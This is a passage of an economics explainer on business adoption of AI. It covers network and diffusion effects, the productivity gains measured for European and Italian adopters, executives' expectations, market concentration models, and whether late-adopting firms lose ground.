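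Lin found that hospitals' decisions were strategic complements, meaning that one hospital's adoption made adoption more attractive to others. A hospital could also earn more by choosing the system that was already dominant in its area. A plausible reason is that hospitals with the same system can exchange patients' records more easily. A hospital might then follow its neighbours even if it doesn't fear their competition or learn from them whether the technology works. The same could happen with AI wherever firms need to exchange data, as wholesalers and their customers do, but a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters gains nothing when its neighbours use one too.

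Firms' connections to one another also help predict whether they use AI. In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke and colleagues not only identified AI adopters in German-speaking countries from the text of websites but also used the links between the sites to map a network of firms. A firm was more likely to use AI if it was in an industry or region that produced a lot of knowledge about AI, if it had direct links to firms with deep AI knowledge, or if it was well connected within the network of AI firms.

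These are correlations, and a software company may link to an AI laboratory because it already works with AI. The links also run mostly to partners, customers and sources of knowledge, so the study is better evidence about learning than about rivalry. But the adopters formed a fairly closed group. If knowledge of AI spreads mainly inside that group, a plasterer whose website links only to a trade association and a paint supplier will hear little about it, even if many firms elsewhere have adopted it.

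## Do firms that adopt late lose ground?

A plasterer who has never heard of AI can lose work to rivals who use it to send quotations faster or charge less. The share of the trade's work done by firms using AI then grows even if no more firms adopt it. This reallocation can close a gap in adoption only if AI improves its users' performance enough for customers and workers to move to them.

### Why simple comparisons exaggerate the gain

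Firms that use AI tend to be more productive than firms that don't, partly because firms that are already productive often adopt first. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms with high output per worker, many staff and high pay were the most likely to use AI.

Suppose there are 100 well-run firms whose workers each produce $120,000 a year, and 100 ordinary firms whose workers each produce $100,000. AI raises output by 4% in any firm that uses it. If 40 of the well-run firms and 10 of the ordinary ones adopt it, output per worker averages about $120,600 among users and $108,000 among the rest. The gap is almost 12%, but nearly two-thirds of it existed before any of them adopted AI.

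Official data point to a similar distortion. In most of the countries Calvino and colleagues studied, AI users had no significant advantage over firms with similar skills and similar technology apart from AI. To find AI's own effect, researchers have to estimate how its users would have done without it.

### What AI did for European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses a yearly survey by the European Investment Bank of about 12,000 EU firms outside finance and 800 American ones, from 2019 to 2024. Firms that used AI were about 16% more productive, measured by sales per worker, than non-users of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year. When the researchers also controlled for profits, debts, assets and investment, the difference shrank to 2.8%.

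To deal with the differences that remained, they matched each European firm with the five most similar American firms in its industry and size class. They judged similarity by investment per worker, whether the firm had issued shares or bonds, whether it had introduced new products or processes, and whether it had a formal system for monitoring its performance. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI itself. They reasoned that an American firm's decision can't depend on European subsidies or on the talent of an individual European manager.

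By this method, AI raised sales per worker by 4.1%, with a margin of error from less than 1% to nearly 8%. It had no significant effect on the number of jobs.

The method probably removes less of the distortion than it seems to. A European firm counts as an adopter because its investment, financing, innovation and monitoring resemble those of American firms that use AI. A firm with those habits may be more productive even without AI, and the final comparison doesn't hold innovation or monitoring equal, so good management may explain part of the 4.1%. The survey question covered "big data analytics" as well as AI, so some of the adopters may only have been analysing large sets of sales records.

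The gains differed a great deal by size.

| Workers | Effect of AI on sales per worker |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −5.9% (not significant) |
| 10 to 49 | −4.1% (not significant) |
| 50 to 249 | +4.0% (weak evidence) |
| 250 or more | +7.9% |

The figures for small firms are too imprecise to show that AI harmed them, but they show no sign of a gain either. A small builder that doesn't use AI may therefore lose little business to a small builder that does. An independent shop that competes with a national chain is in a worse position, because the chain belongs to the group with the clearest gains.

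Firms that invested in training, software or data also gained more from AI. The effect of AI on sales per worker was 5.9 points larger for each extra 1% of total assets a firm spent on training, and 2.4 points larger for each extra 1% spent on software and data. Spending on machinery made no difference. This fits the complementary-investment explanation, but firms that choose to train their staff most may do well for other reasons.

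In *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, Bank of Italy economists Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) compared Italian firms with their own past. They used a survey from the third quarter of 2024 that covered firms with at least 50 workers in industry and non-financial services, excluding construction. About 11% of the firms already used AI, 28% planned to within two years, and 33% said it wasn't important to their business. The study compared the first group with the third and excluded all other firms.

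If value added per worker (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, divided by staff) grew by 15% among AI users and 10% among other firms, the method's estimate of AI's effect would be 5 percentage points. Like the comparison of American manufacturers with their own past, this method removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a good location.

AI raised value added per worker by 5.2% and operating profit per worker by 11.9%. Operating profit as a share of sales rose by 2 percentage points. Total employment didn't change significantly, but the share of white-collar workers rose by 0.7 percentage points and the share of manual workers fell by 1.1. Ropele and Tagliabracci warn that the manual share was already trending differently in the two groups of firms.

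The survey didn't record when firms adopted AI, so the researchers assumed that all of them started in 2023, when AI use in Italy was accelerating. If a firm had adopted AI in 2019, some of its gains would be counted in the "before" period, making AI look less useful than it was. Other weaknesses could make AI look more useful. The researchers allowed for different conditions in only four broad sectors, so makers of medical devices and makers of floor tiles are both treated as manufacturers. If demand for medical devices grew faster after 2022 and their makers were more likely to use AI, the method would attribute the effect of that demand to AI. The survey question on AI use also listed cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI. About 1,300 firms were eligible to answer it, so the results probably depend on only about 150 users.

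### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how much AI had changed productivity and employment at their own firms over the past three years, and what change they expected over the next three. Because this method doesn't compare firms with each other, the results aren't distorted simply because some firms are better run. But executives have to guess how their firms would have done without AI.

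About nine in ten firms reported no effect on productivity or jobs. The average productivity gain was 0.29% over three years, counting a small effect (up to 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. That is less than a tenth of the gains estimated for European and Italian adopters.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The average gain would be 0.29% across all firms if 11% of them gained about 2.6% each and the rest gained nothing. Most of the 69% of firms that said they used AI were probably using it lightly, whereas the Italian firms were asked whether AI was important to their business, which would have identified more serious users. Some firms may also have gained a few percent without their executives noticing, since sales per worker can change by that much in an ordinary year. Even so, the gap between the results suggests that 4% or 5% is too high for a typical user.

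Expectations are higher than reported effects, especially in the countries where more firms use AI.

| | Firms using AI | Effect on jobs so far | Expected productivity gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | −0.14% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | 0.9% |

Across the four countries, executives on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, though 60% expected it to have no effect on productivity. These forecasts deserve some weight because the American and British panels usually predict their own sales and staff numbers fairly accurately a year ahead, but executives are less familiar with the effects of AI than with sales and staffing.

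British executives in information and communications expected a gain of 2.8%, while those in construction, hotels and restaurants expected much less. If they are right, firms in the lagging industries will face less pressure from rivals that use AI, at least until 2028. Executives at larger firms expected bigger gains, which would widen the gap between large and small firms.

### Have customers and workers moved?

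A firm can become more productive without taking customers from its rivals. A hypothetical Italian manufacturer has sales of €100 million, wage costs of €22 million and an operating profit of €17 million. If AI reduces its material waste enough to raise profit to €19 million, and nothing else changes, value added per worker rises by about 5%, operating profit per worker by about 12%, and operating profit as a share of sales by 2 percentage points. These gains, made with no change in sales, are almost exactly those that Ropele and Tagliabracci found.

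That doesn't prove that Italian adopters kept the same customers, but their prices are consistent with that. By 2024, adopters' selling prices had changed no differently from those of other firms. Adopters expected to raise prices by 0.4 points less than other firms over the following year, so customers may benefit later. Only 3.6% of the firms that used AI or planned to said that its main purpose was to widen their range of products. More than half wanted to improve their processes, which customers would notice only if it led to lower prices or quicker service.

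The EU study gives a little more reason to expect customers to switch to adopters, because it measured sales. If adopters' sales per worker rose by 4% and their staff numbers stayed the same, their total sales also rose by about 4%. Suppose they began with 20% of an industry's sales and the other firms' sales didn't change. Their share would then be 20.8 / 100.8, or 20.6%. Late adopters as a group would lose 0.6 points of market share, which few of them would notice. Even if adopters gained another 4% every year, their share would reach only 27% after ten years, and Aldasoro and colleagues describe the gain as a one-off.

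Adopters also had little room to undercut their rivals on price, other things being equal. In the EU study, their average wage rose by 3.3% while sales per worker rose by 4.1%, so their wage cost per euro of sales fell by less than 1%. In Germany, though, firms using AI cut prices after learning how many of their rivals also used it.

Adopters' higher pay might instead attract workers from late adopters, but neither European study found that adopters' workforces grew. The average wage may also have risen because adopters hired more office staff and fewer manual workers, as they did in Italy, without paying anyone more for the same job.

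Early adopters can lose ground for a while. American factories that adopted AI before the chatbot era became less productive at first, so a rival that had waited would have had the advantage during that period.

Employment could also be a poor measure of which firms are gaining ground. If executives are right that AI will let them produce more with fewer people, an adopter could take customers from its rivals while its own workforce shrinks. Anyone measuring reallocation only by employment would then conclude that the adopter was losing ground.

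### Will the largest firms pull away?

If large firms gain most from AI, they might take over industries where small firms now do much of the work. Firooz and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and North Carolina State University, built a model in which this happens at first but later reverses.

Firms in the model differ in productivity, and the more productive ones are larger. Using AI requires a fixed cost, so only firms above a certain level of productivity pay it. When AI becomes cheaper, industries change in three steps:

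1. The existing users, which are mostly large, use more AI. Their costs fall and they take sales from everyone else.
2. Some smaller firms now find the fixed cost worth paying. They adopt AI and win sales back from the largest firms.
3. While few firms use AI, the large users' gains outweigh the smaller firms' gains, so concentration rises. As adoption spreads further down the size range, the balance tips and concentration falls.

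In a simplified example, a region has one large builders' merchant with 40% of sales and twelve small ones with 5% each. AI makes any merchant that uses it 20% more attractive to customers, and each merchant's share of sales is proportional to its attractiveness.

| Who uses AI | Share of firms using AI | Large merchant's sales | Each small merchant with AI | Each small merchant without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
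| Nobody | 0% | 40.0% | – | 5.0% |
| The large one | 8% | 44.4% | – | 4.6% |
| The large one and six small ones | 54% | 42.1% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Everyone | 100% | 40.0% | 5.0% | – |

Small merchants without AI keep losing sales even after concentration begins to fall, because they start losing them to other small merchants as well.

Firooz and colleagues fitted their model to American data, including the Census Bureau's adoption rate of 18% for the winter of 2025–26. Concentration in the model peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The peak comes at about the same point if the fixed cost falls instead of the price of AI. Concentration still rises and then falls if firms can use their own data to improve their AI, which favours large firms. Since American adoption has passed 15%, they forecast that concentration will probably fall as AI spreads further.

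The model's own adoption rate came out at 15.2% instead of 18%, which puts the American economy almost exactly at the turning point, so slightly different settings might place it on the other side and change the forecast. The model also uses one adoption rate for the whole economy. If the same turning point applied to each industry separately, information and finance would be far past it. Manufacturing, at about 12% in late 2025, would still have been below it, although at a speed of 0.5 a year it would have reached 15% about six months later.

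Lower concentration wouldn't necessarily mean lower markups. In the model, average markups keep rising if adoption spreads because AI itself gets cheaper, since users' costs fall faster than their prices. Markups rise and then fall if adoption spreads because the fixed cost drops.

Firooz and colleagues also looked for the pattern in data on American listed companies. They measured AI use by the share of a company's job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger rise in that share went with a rise about 8 points larger in the leading firm's share of its industry's sales. From 2019 to 2025, the link was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. That fits a turning point, but the pandemic also disrupted sales in those years and could have hidden the link. Markups rose more in AI-heavy industries in both periods, by about 5% and then 4%.

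*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study, helps explain why markups stayed linked to AI by separating firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Using AI other than generative AI was not associated with a significant rise in market power, but AI patenting was associated with faster growth in markups, particularly in information and communications technology, where firms sell AI. Companies that advertise for AI specialists are often building or adapting AI, so the job advertisements probably capture developers better than they capture users, such as a wholesaler with a chatbot subscription.

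The OECD study has only descriptive evidence on generative AI, which points both to opportunities for smaller firms and to advantages for firms that already had stronger capabilities. The EU results by firm size fit the second pattern better, but they end in 2024 and mostly cover older kinds of AI.

### How long can a laggard last?

OECD economists had already found that slow firms can survive competition for a long time. In *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry worldwide with all the others. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year among the leaders and 0.6% among the rest, which widened the gap between them by about 30%. In services, the growth rates were about 3.6% and 0.4%, and the gap widened by more than 45%.

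The leaders were the top 5% of firms in each year, so the figures don't show that particular firms pulled away for good. They do show that the rest fell further behind despite imitation and firm closures. The productivity gap, after allowing for equipment, widened most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition.

Small firms can survive a disadvantage because their owners can accept a lower income. If rivals with AI force prices down by 2%, a plumber with $400,000 in sales and an income of $60,000 after costs loses $8,000, or 13% of that income. The loss is unlikely to close the business if the plumber owns the van, has regular customers and plans to retire in six years. The business may close when the plumber retires, and its customers will then go to other firms. In trades full of owners like this one, reallocation could depend more on when people retire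 than on how good AI is.

New firms may change an industry faster, since the euro area survey found that the youngest firms tend to use AI most intensively. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their surveys don't cover new firms, and that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, with a further rise since early 2025. AI can't have started the increase, which began before chatbots were widely available, and the count includes all kinds of new businesses, from cafés to software firms.

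Many AI start-ups never grow into rivals. The OECD study describes a lively market for them, with plenty of venture capital, but large established firms often buy them. If a bank buys a start-up that checks loan applications with AI, the bank's customers get the benefit without switching banks. The purchase helps the bank catch up but also removes a competitor that might have put pressure on slower banks.

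These studies don't show how many late adopters have closed. Aldasoro and colleagues pooled the answers from each year's survey and didn't follow firms until they closed. Italian firms had to be in business in 2024 to answer the question about AI. If the weakest non-users had already closed, the survivors would look better than late adopters as a whole, and the study would understate how much firms lose by falling behind. The San Francisco model fixes the number of firms, so laggards shrink but never close. None of the studies measures what share of a traditional industry new AI-based firms have won.

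An example shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose 20 of an industry's 100 firms use AI, none of the others ever adopts it, and each year 5% of the users and 10% of the non-users close. The adoption rate after five years then depends mainly on how many of the firms that replace the closed ones use AI.

| Firms that replace the closed ones | Adoption rate after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
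| As many as closed, half of them using AI | 35% |
| As many as closed, all of them using AI | 53% |

If no new firms enter, closures raise the adoption rate by only 5 points in five years, even with non-users closing twice as often as users. The American adoption rate rose by 7 points in the eleven months to October 2026, far too fast for closures to explain much of the increase. To detect reallocation, researchers should therefore look first at whether new builders, hauliers and shops start out using AI.
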